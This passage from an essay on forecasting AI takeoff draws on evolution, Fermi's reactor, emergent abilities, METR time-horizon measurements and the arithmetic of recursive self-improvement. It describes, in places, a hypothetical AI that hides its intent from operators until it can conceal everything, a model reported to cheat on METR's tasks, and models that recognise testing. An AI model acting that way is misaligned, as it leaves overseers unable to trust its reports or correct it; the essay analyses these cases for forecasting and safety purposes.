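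*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) explains why the older limits were too strict. It measures the cost of selection by how unequally individuals reproduce. If only the carriers of a new gene are allowed to breed, the gene takes over in one generation, but most of that selection makes it spread faster, and little of it makes it more likely to spread at all. This case yields one bit of information per unit of cost. Weak selection can yield up to as many bits per unit of cost as there are individuals in the population.

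Evolution therefore stores information most efficiently by changing many genes slightly. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 gene sites each. Although total selection was very weak and shifted each site only a little, the sites together held 88 bits of information about the favoured trait. Populations that did not mix their genes through sex held less information for the same amount of selection.

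This weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the small number of genes that selection could have added to the human line. If selection can work on thousands of sites at once, the design may have changed more than a count of new genes suggests. However, our ancestors may not have come near this higher limit.

Some changes also can't spread until others have. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* calculates that a gene with a 1% advantage needs 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million. At that rate, only about 87 such changes could have spread one after another since the split, regardless of how many others spread at the same time.

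### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In the late 1980s the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Each day his laboratory moves one-hundredth of every population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria double between six and seven times to regain their former number. By 2019 the experiment had passed 68,000 generations, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*. The same number of human generations would take 1.7 million years. Every population was still adapting after 61,500 generations, though some biologists might have expected improvement to stop after a few thousand.

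The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose, but their flasks also contain citrate at about twelve times the concentration. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces this to a 1950 recipe, which included so much citrate because it made a particular test with penicillin work better. Laboratories kept the recipe after that reason no longer applied. *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so nothing was eating this large supply of food.

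After about 31,000 generations, or some thirteen years, one of the twelve populations became the first to use citrate, though only weakly. About ten months later, by 33,000 generations, some of its members used it well and the population had grown several-fold.

The ability to use citrate depended on the bacteria's earlier evolution. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes how the bacteria in this flask had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of other cells. This seems to have altered their chemistry so that a little citrate, previously harmful, became useful. A mutation then switched on a citrate transporter that the bacteria already had but did not use when oxygen was present. Weak citrate users might still have died out if their rivals had been improving quickly, but by then large improvements had become rare.

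A jump happened here despite fast feedback and tiny changes, because an overhang had built up that took several changes to release. Repeated trials did not make the jump predictable either. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that none of the other flasks produced citrate users in the next twenty years.

Some researchers dispute how much Lenski's experiment shows about luck in evolution. In 2016 they reported that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use in 12 to 100 generations when they selected for it directly. Lenski's bacteria always had glucose, so a weak early ability to use citrate helped them much less. Changing what selection favoured shortened the wait by a factor of at least 300, far more than anyone could have gained by making the bacteria divide faster. This supports Christiano's view that the target matters.

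### Why complicated products improve slowly

Faster feedback also helps less when the parts of a product depend on one another. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modelled a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. Each trial changes one component, which gives new random costs to *d* components, including the one changed. The manufacturer keeps the change only if the total cost of those *d* components falls.

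In the simplest case, the technology has a single component, and each trial produces a possible new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. A trial that finds a lower cost halves it on average. Once the cost has halved, a random draw is half as likely to beat it, so the next improvement takes about twice as many trials to find. The cost therefore falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of trials.

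When a change affects several components, it is harder to find one that lowers their total cost. After *t* trials, the cost is roughly proportional to:

*t* raised to the power −1 ÷ (*γ* × *d*)

where *γ* is the difficulty of improving a single component. If *γ* × *d* is one, ten times as many trials cut the cost by 90%. If it is three, they cut it by only 54%, and halving the cost takes eight times as many trials. The second case matches a common pattern in industry, where costs fall by about 20% each time total production doubles, though production is only a stand-in for the number of trials.

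In the model, faster feedback also does not make progress smoother. When several components are equally hard to improve, their gains average out and the total cost falls steadily. In one simulated product, a single component was much harder to improve than the rest and came to account for most of the cost. The total barely changed until a rare trial improved that component, and then it dropped sharply. Running the trials ten times as fast would have brought these drops closer together without making them smaller.

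Real engineers don't make changes at random, as the model assumes, and McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer should do better. They propose checking the model against the design records of real products but don't do so. In AI, the model describes experiments better than training steps, since each training step adjusts all of a network's parameters in a calculated direction. It is useful for a forecaster to know whether one hard problem now accounts for most of an AI system's failures, because solving it could produce a jump in performance however quickly the laboratory runs its trials.

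### One trend at two reporting intervals

Even a process without bottlenecks can look smooth or abrupt depending on how often people see the results. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model of costs, the change from the steady trend grows in proportion to time, while the typical total of the random shocks grows only with the square root of time.

Suppose an AI system's score doubles every 26 weeks, an average gain of 2.7% a week, and a typical weekly shock is equally large.

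| Report | Average change | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Up 2.7% | No change to up 5.5% |
| Yearly | Multiplied by 4 | Multiplied by 3.3 to 4.8 |

Someone who reads the weekly reports sees the score change a little or not at all in each of 52 weeks, while someone who reads only the yearly report sees it quadruple at once. Both see the same trend, and neither sees a discontinuity, because anyone who had read last year's report would have expected another fourfold rise.

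If each feedback round took a quarter as long and still brought the same gain, progress per round would be as smooth as before. But the score would double eight times a year instead of twice, so it would rise 256-fold in a year. By the AI Impacts formula, the result in the first yearly report after the change would be three years ahead of the old trend (8 ÷ 2 − 1). A ten-year discontinuity in a single report would require rounds eleven times as fast if reports are yearly, and 41 times as fast if they are quarterly, because less of the extra progress falls between one quarterly report and the next.

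Fast feedback therefore favours smooth progress per round but a steep rise per month. It is weak evidence about whether there will be a discontinuity, so I give it a likelihood ratio of about one, which leaves the probability at 5%. It matters a great deal for takeoff speed, though, because elections, laws and safety reviews proceed in calendar time.

### What does not speed up

A round can't be shorter than its slowest part. Suppose an experiment takes 30 days, with 10 for writing code and analysing results and 20 for running the chips. If AI agents cut the researchers' part to one day, the experiment still takes 21 days, and the laboratory completes only about 1.4 times as many experiments in the same period.

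Large experiments need computing power that companies also want for training new models and serving customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of the models it released. A company could shorten a training run by using more chips, but developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models. The chips come from factories that take years to build.

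Tests in the real world can be slower still. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, even if a computer designed the drug quickly. Testing whether a company can trust an AI system with year-long projects would likewise take a year, unless success on shorter tasks predicts success on long ones. Developers can train AI systems on short tasks millions of times, so the abilities that someone can check within minutes should improve fastest.

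People also need time to review a finished system. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing and adjustment. Slow review, like a pause in training, can make the steps between releases larger, and outsiders see little of what happens in between.

### Comparing rounds of the same kind

People misuse this criterion when they compare one field's fastest round with another's slowest. For example, comparing an AI training step of five or six seconds with a human generation of 25 years makes AI seem about 140 million times as fast. If the same generation is compared with the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ratio is about ten.

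Animals also have a fast round of trial and feedback, because they learn during their lives. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion adjustments in twenty years, about a thousand times the number of steps in Meta's training run. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so learning can't build up over generations unless other animals copy it. Developers also usually train each new model from scratch, but they keep the code, the data and the results of their experiments.

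The opposite mistake is to make AI look slow by comparing the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra with the hours a programmer needs to fix a bug. A sceptic who did this could conclude that ordinary software gets much better feedback.

To avoid both mistakes, a forecaster can choose a round that ends in something comparable in each field, such as a complete system that has to work outside the laboratory. The forecaster can then count the rounds between two systems and find the largest gain in any one round. Release dates and public test scores are enough to do this for AI model generations. Only AI companies can do it for experiments, since they rarely publish how many they ran or how many failed.

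## Whether intermediate versions can be seen

AI companies keep most of their experiments to themselves, but they sell the results, and each new product gives outsiders another point on a trend. People who expect gradual progress often say that intermediate versions will come before any very powerful system and give everyone warning. That claim raises three separate questions:

- Usefulness: does the weaker version have a fair share of the effect that the forecast is about?
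- Measurement: can the developer tell how close the weaker version is to the stronger one?
- Visibility: can people outside the project see any of this?

The usefulness of intermediate versions affects whether progress jumps, while how well they are measured and who can see them affect who gets a warning. A developer may see a jump coming months before anyone outside the project does.

### Weaker versions in evolution and technology

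Human evolution had plenty of intermediate versions. *Homo erectus* made stone tools and lived in Africa and Asia for well over a million years, and Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Both did well enough in their own surroundings, but had at most a tiny fraction of the effect that humans later had on the planet. Our own species also had little effect for most of its history, which suggests that having a large effect took more than a better brain.

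Every species between chimpanzees and us has died out, so anyone comparing living species sees one large gap instead of many small ones. Nobody measured the extinct species while they were alive, and the fossil record is patchy. Palaeontologists had no chimpanzee fossils until 2005, when two researchers described a few teeth about half a million years old.

Technology usually does better on all three questions. The arquebus, a fifteenth-century handgun, was slower to fire and much less accurate than a crossbow, but it was easier to use and did more damage. Armies bought it, which gave gunsmiths a reason to improve it. Buyers and rivals could handle the weapons and compare prices. Today's buyers and rivals can also read patents and published test results.

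### What a slightly worse version is worth

Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to arrive before an incredibly intelligent one and to have almost as much effect. Yudkowsky replies with the example of an almost-critical nuclear pile. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he also asks where the earlier company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Similarly, he asks whether a paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, if it appeared a year earlier, produced a currency with a tenth of the transactions. He thinks a precursor can fall short twice, first in turning insights into ability and then in turning ability into effect.

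His AlphaFold example is more useful because both versions exist. The first AlphaFold gave good warning of what was coming by showing that AI could predict the shapes of proteins fairly well. According to Yudkowsky, only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of working them out.

AI Impacts calls the same problem "payoff thresholds". Boats may improve steadily, but at some point one can first reach the next island. Half a word processor is no use to someone who wants to write a letter. AI Impacts nevertheless gives a reason to expect smooth progress in value. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at 500 metres per second, gunmakers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay much more for a much better gun, so value for money would hardly change.

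This argument is theoretical, and AI Impacts supports it mainly with the case of nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful than earlier bombs but not clearly cheaper for the same power. The argument also assumes that the gunmakers know where the threshold is. If they don't, nobody will spend a hundred times as much to reach it, and someone may cross it cheaply by accident.

AI has many useful intermediate versions by this standard, since people already pay for systems that can do only part of a job. Yudkowsky worries that some effects still have thresholds. He imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to catch it. A slightly better AI that could hide everything might act, so a small improvement in the ability to hide would raise the danger from almost nothing to very great. The weaker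 AI would also mislead its operators about this danger, because they would see a well-behaved system.

### Two jumps that were visible in another quantity

The 1919 flight across the Atlantic was one of the largest jumps in the AI Impacts study, but it did not surprise people who followed aviation. In the AI Impacts record of crossing speeds, the steamship *Oregon* crossed at 18.6 knots in 1884. By 1909 the fastest liners averaged about 26 knots, a gain of roughly three knots a decade. Ten years later, Alcock and Brown crossed in a converted bomber at 106 knots, a jump that nothing in the earlier crossing speeds suggested.

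The records for aircraft did:

| Year | Longest flight | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 24 miles | 38 mph |
| 1909 | 146 miles | 48 mph |
| 1912 | 628 miles | 108 mph |
| 1914 | 1,181 miles | 135 mph |

The record flight distance doubled about every year and a half from 1905 to 1914. A forecaster who extended that trend in June 1914 would have expected a flight of 1,600 miles, enough to cross the ocean, by early 1915. The First World War began a few weeks later, and the *Daily Mail* suspended its prize until the war ended.

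The forecaster could also have estimated the size of the jump. In February 1914 Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles over Germany in 16 hours and 20 minutes, averaging about 65 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of the fastest liner. The fastest aircraft then flew at more than four times the liner's speed but could not fly nearly as far. The first crossing would therefore probably be two to four times as fast as the record, and it was about four times as fast.

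Missiles followed the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the record stands at 288 knots in 1945, set by the Lockheed Constellation, an airliner. The next entry is the Soviet R-7 missile of 1957, at around 10,000 knots, which is a jump of about 500 years. The speed is uncertain, but it makes little difference, because the distance dictates how fast a ballistic missile has to go. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, its speed over the ground on the most efficient path is:

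speed = √(*g* × distance ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, close to the 7,000 that Grace gives for the shortest crossing. To make a jump of less than a hundred years, the R-7 would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed less than 300 kilometres away.

Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a ground speed of about 2,400 knots by the same formula, more than eight times that of the Constellation, but its range of about 200 miles was far too short to reach America. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have forecast the jump. The jump would not have happened if rockets had improved only as fast as aeroplanes.

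In both cases, the headline quantity, crossing speed, could not improve until a precursor, range, reached a certain level. A forecaster should watch both. People in 1910 had a good reason to pick range, because they knew how wide the Atlantic was. The choice is still easier in hindsight, since aircraft were also flying higher and becoming heavier and more powerful.

Superconductors are a case where experts put the threshold in the wrong place. Physicists understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, which was not far above the earlier trend, but the material was very strange. A year later a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. The only warning had come about a year earlier, when an unexpected kind of material took the record.

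### Fermi's pile

The physicist Enrico Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how a developer can watch a threshold approach. In late 1942 his team built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, by stacking layers of graphite bricks, many of them with lumps of uranium inside. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself in such a pile depends on the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if the factor is below one and sustains itself at one.

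The team had to infer this factor. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. If the materials were only just good enough for the factor to reach one in an infinitely large pile, the foil's activity, *A*, would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, *R*, and *R*² ÷ *A* would stay constant. With better materials the activity grows faster, so *R*² ÷ *A* falls. It reaches zero at the critical size, where the activity would become infinite.

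| Layers built | Activity of the foil (*A*) | *R*² ÷ *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The activity in the middle column rises more and more steeply, so it is hard to tell where it will end. The right-hand column falls fairly steadily towards zero. A straight line through its values at layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, seven layers too early. A line through its values at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. The team stopped at layer 57, where the multiplication factor was about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing strips out.

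According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account by the physicist Henry Smyth, Fermi's pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Earlier experiments on smaller piles had slightly underestimated the quality of the materials. Builders who followed the plan without measuring would have crossed the threshold well before they expected to. Fermi's team had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, long before the pile reached the critical layer, and removed them once a day to check how close it was.

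Yudkowsky is right that the pile was useless as a source of power an hour before it became critical. Even on its first run, on 2 December 1942, it produced only about half a watt. Although its power output showed no trend to extrapolate, *R*² ÷ *A*, measured on the incomplete pile, gave several weeks of notice to the people who had the numbers. Everyone else had no notice, since Smyth's account came out in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the government declassified Fermi's report only in 1951.

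AI developers have no equivalent of *R*² ÷ *A*. They can measure many things as their systems grow, but no theory specifies which measure to follow or what value marks a threshold.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have argued over whether language models cross thresholds. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues defined an "emergent" ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected tasks on which models did no better than chance across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger sizes. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

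Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a task has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. Suppose also that each digit is independent of the others:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
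|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only fully correct answers count, a model that steadily gets better at single digits can seem to make no progress at arithmetic for a long time and then learn it suddenly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two strict marking schemes. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by marking them strictly.

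Wei answered that a nearly right sum is no use to the person who asked for it. The chance of a right digit is a precursor quantity, like the range of an aircraft, and the chance of a right answer is the headline measure. The jump in right answers is real to a user, but a developer who tracks single digits can anticipate it. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that carry out long tasks. If an agent's steps are independent and it can't correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time when it succeeds at 99% of its steps, and about 90% of the time when it succeeds at 99.9%.

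Marking schemes probably don't fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother marking.

Researchers have since turned from this dispute to trying to predict when abilities will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models some extra training on a task they could not yet do, which made the ability appear in smaller models than usual. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without extra training. This range is short, since a new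 generation of models often uses much more than four times as much computing power as the last.

Erik Jones and colleagues studied a different problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A harmful response that never appears in a small test may still appear when millions of people use the model. Using the highest probabilities of such a response in a small sample of questions, they could forecast whether it would appear across up to a thousand times as many questions. They can use this method to predict how an existing model will behave when more people use it, but not what its successor will be able to do. A forecaster still has to know which ability to look for, as the researchers in both studies did.

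### What outsiders could measure in 2026

The time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI ability, is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026), the non-profit that produces the measure, had trouble applying it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

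The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so this gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The same model could therefore look like a routine improvement or a large jump, depending on how cheating is counted.

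METR had already warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because too few of them were long enough. A ceiling like this is a particular problem for detecting discontinuities, because two systems above it may get similar scores even if one is far better. A jump past the ceiling would show up as a high score, but the size of the jump would be unknown.

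In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for publicly available models. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Two of the new tests require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

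The grading test should give better warning than a count of useful designs, because grades can become slightly less wrong with each model. The count will stay at zero until a model is good enough, so it shows no trend before then, like the power output of Fermi's unfinished pile.

The computer scientist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons were misleading even before the tasks ran out, because tests favour work that a computer can mark as right or wrong and real work is messier. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the AI systems there can manage only much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. If he is right, the public measure overstates how useful current systems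 are, and outsiders can check this only when a company publishes its own data. He uses little from Anthropic because it has not released data of the same quality.

Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to infer from a test how they will behave in ordinary use.

### Models the public doesn't get

Outsiders often can't use a company's best system, either because it is still in development or because the company restricts access to it. OpenAI, for example, first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026.

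METR got an unusual look inside Anthropic that autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff interviews, results from unreleased models, and data on the company's training methods and computing power use. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, it estimated that its systems were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times and attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models it included. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible.

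In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone looking only at the public models could see one sudden step, at Anthropic's Mythos model, in an otherwise unchanged trend. With the internal models included, he argues, the same history looks like a general acceleration. Progress that was faster but fairly continuous inside the company could therefore look like a jump to the public.

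This access produced less public evidence than it might have. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers go faster. That may well be true, which is a problem for any plan that relies on visibility, because the measurements that would best warn the public may also be the most useful to rivals. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should.

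### What the criterion is worth

Of the three questions, only usefulness should change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a jump. AI scores well on it, since weaker systems already have customers, while Fermi's unfinished pile had no power to sell. But this is nearly the same as observing that AI progress has been gradual so far, which is a result and not a cause. It also doesn't rule out a later threshold, perhaps when a system can work for months without anyone checking it. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of gradual progress seems reasonable, which would lower the 5% chance of a jump from the earlier criteria to between 3% and 4%.

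How well people can measure and see AI progress belongs in a separate forecast of when they will notice it. AI developers can measure their systems better than outsiders can, but not nearly as well as Fermi could measure his pile. Governments and the public see less, and later. It is a mistake to treat a lack of public signs as evidence that nothing is happening, because newspaper readers in July 1945 had no signs of a nuclear bomb. It is also a mistake to treat every surprising release as a discontinuity. When a new public model is far ahead of the last one, a forecaster needs to know how many unreleased models came between them and how large each step was.

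## Whether the product improves its own making

Some unreleased models are already helping to build their successors. This is recursive improvement, a loop in which a product speeds up the development of its next version. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff base their argument on it.

The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage. Yudkowsky later extended Good's idea and, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), popularised the name "recursive self-improvement".

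A better AI can do AI research, which makes both comparisons awkward. Natural selection didn't get better at selecting as our ancestors' brains grew, and a better bridge doesn't help engineers design the next one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop Good described can run through AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computer chips together, as long as the gains from one cycle make the next more productive. It doesn't require a single program rewriting its own code, as people often picture. The gains also have to last. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, gives the example of a model that uses more computing power on a hard question and may find a better answer, but is unchanged when the next question arrives.

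### Is there really no precedent?

Evolution has improved its own workings. In six of Richard Lenski's twelve flasks, the bacteria evolved faults in DNA repair that made mutations far more common, which gave selection more variants to work on. In 2011 Robert Woods and colleagues studied frozen samples from generation 500 of one flask. The lineage that later took over was still less fit at that point than the one it replaced, but it had more room to improve, a capacity biologists call evolvability. Sexual reproduction is a much older example, since it lets helpful genes from different parents end up in the same animal. But these changes were rare and didn't lead to further ones at an increasing rate.

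Machine tools are a closer match. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut new screws by following a long, accurate screw built into the machine. A careful worker could use such a lathe to make a slightly better screw, then put that screw into the next lathe. People have used tools to make better tools ever since without an explosion of improvement, because a more accurate lathe made the human toolmakers' work easier but didn't add to their number or make them more inventive.

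The same is true of computer chips, which engineers design with software that runs on earlier chips. Nick Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual pace of doubling in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, a very good return of roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Even so, chip progress didn't accelerate on its own, because a good return on research isn't enough when people still do all the research.

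Over the very long run, economic growth did accelerate itself. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas about farming. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the past million years, the larger the world's population was, the faster it grew. This loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer families chose to have fewer children, and population growth has fallen by more than half since its peak in the 1960s.

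Other inventions made each researcher's work go further. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions writing, printing and digital networks, which let people keep and share results so that others didn't have to work them out again. Progress can then speed up even while each new improvement takes more work. (Culture has improved its own means of transmission in much the same way.)

"No precedent" is too strong, because earlier products also helped people improve how they were made. Extra food gave the world more inventors but not cleverer ones, and chips gave inventors faster tools. AI differs from these in degree because it can add workers faster. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade, while a company can copy a trained model within minutes. AI also seems to differ in kind, because it could supply both more researchers and better ones.

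AI Impacts accepts that there may be such a loop in AI but doubts that it will matter much, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate. The population loop did dominate, but it took thousands of years. AI Impacts said it would take the argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or a quantitative model that implied very fast growth. Economists have since built several such models.

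### The arithmetic of the loop

The models rest on how hard it is to keep finding improvements. AI software becomes more efficient when developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times this efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If *A* is software efficiency and *E* is cumulative research effort, and both start at one, then:

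*A* = *E* to the power *r*

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort accumulates twice as fast. The rate at which effort accumulates is therefore proportional to *A*.

Take *r* = 1.5. To double *A*, cumulative effort has to grow 1.59-fold (2 to the power 1 ÷ 1.5). The next doubling again needs 1.59-fold growth, and since the total is now larger, that means 1.59 times as much new work. But the researchers are working twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1.59 ÷ 2, or 0.79 times as long as the first. If *r* is 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much new work, and it takes 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

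2 to the power (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

times as long as the one before. When *r* is above one, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and progress accelerates. When *r* is below one, the difficulty wins and progress slows down. At exactly one the two cancel out and the doublings come at a steady pace.

This table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
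|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times as long | 2 years | 14.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a loop like this would probably either stall or explode, because only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce something in between. He is right in the long run, since steady growth needs *r* to be exactly one. Over the first thousand-fold gain, though, a fairly wide range of *r* avoids both a stall and an overnight explosion. Values from 0.9 to 1.2 reach that gain in six to fifteen years.

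Even the bottom row contains no discontinuity. If the tenth doubling takes six weeks instead of the year it would have taken on the old trend, it arrives about ten months early by AI Impacts' formula. A company could make the step look bigger by releasing its sixth doubling and then nothing until the tenth. The public would then see a 16-fold gain after about nine months, roughly 3.3 years ahead of the old trend but still short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. A loop of this kind makes progress very fast long before any single step surprises close observers.

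### How fixed computing power can break the loop

The formula assumes that AI researchers can make progress by thinking alone, but most AI research also needs experiments, which need chips. Suppose that each idea requires a test of a fixed size, and that a laboratory's chips can run 100 tests a day. If a thousand AI researchers propose 10,000 ideas a day, the laboratory still runs only 100 tests. Total effort then grows at a constant rate however good the software gets. With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as long as the last, not 0.79 times, because better software no longer speeds up research, even though the returns to research are unchanged.

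In practice, better software should also reduce the computing power some experiments need. If a test means training a small model to a given level, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many tests. This helps less if the tests that matter are close to full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods have improved faster for very large models (about 2.5-fold a year in pretraining) than for small ones (1.5-fold), which suggests that some good ideas work only with a lot of computing power.

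In their extreme illustration, ability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is the computing power used in training. If *T* is fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further, to 1,000, adds nothing. They also mention a more hopeful explanation, that developers found large-scale methods because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for different methods and find them.

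A loop can also run fast for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two jobs that cost $50 million each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but doesn't help with the other. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on the cheaper job can save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where answers are cheap to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less where checking is expensive, such as in designing a new kind of model.

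Even when a shortage of chips stops AI from speeding up its own development, better AI can bring in revenue that a company spends on more chips and data, which restarts the feedback loop. This is already happening, but only as fast as manufacturing and construction allow. Forecasters should include this effect when thinking in years, but not when asking whether takeoff could happen within months.

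### What anyone knows about the value of *r*

The best-known estimates of *r* come from fields where researchers can compare years of progress with some measure of the work behind it. *Estimating idea production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, sets out methods for this. Its software estimates fall on both sides of one, at about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteers test every proposed change. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this kind of evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that *r* is probably above one. In a companion study, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the lower end and 0.6 times as long at the upper end, so the range covers almost every position in the debate.

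Nobody records research effort directly, so for all these estimates researchers infer it from staff numbers, publications or the number of tests. The estimates also cover a period when people did the work and the supply of chips kept growing. If progress depended on the chips, the same *r* would not hold for AI researchers limited to a fixed number of them. A past average also can't show how soon the easy ideas will run out.

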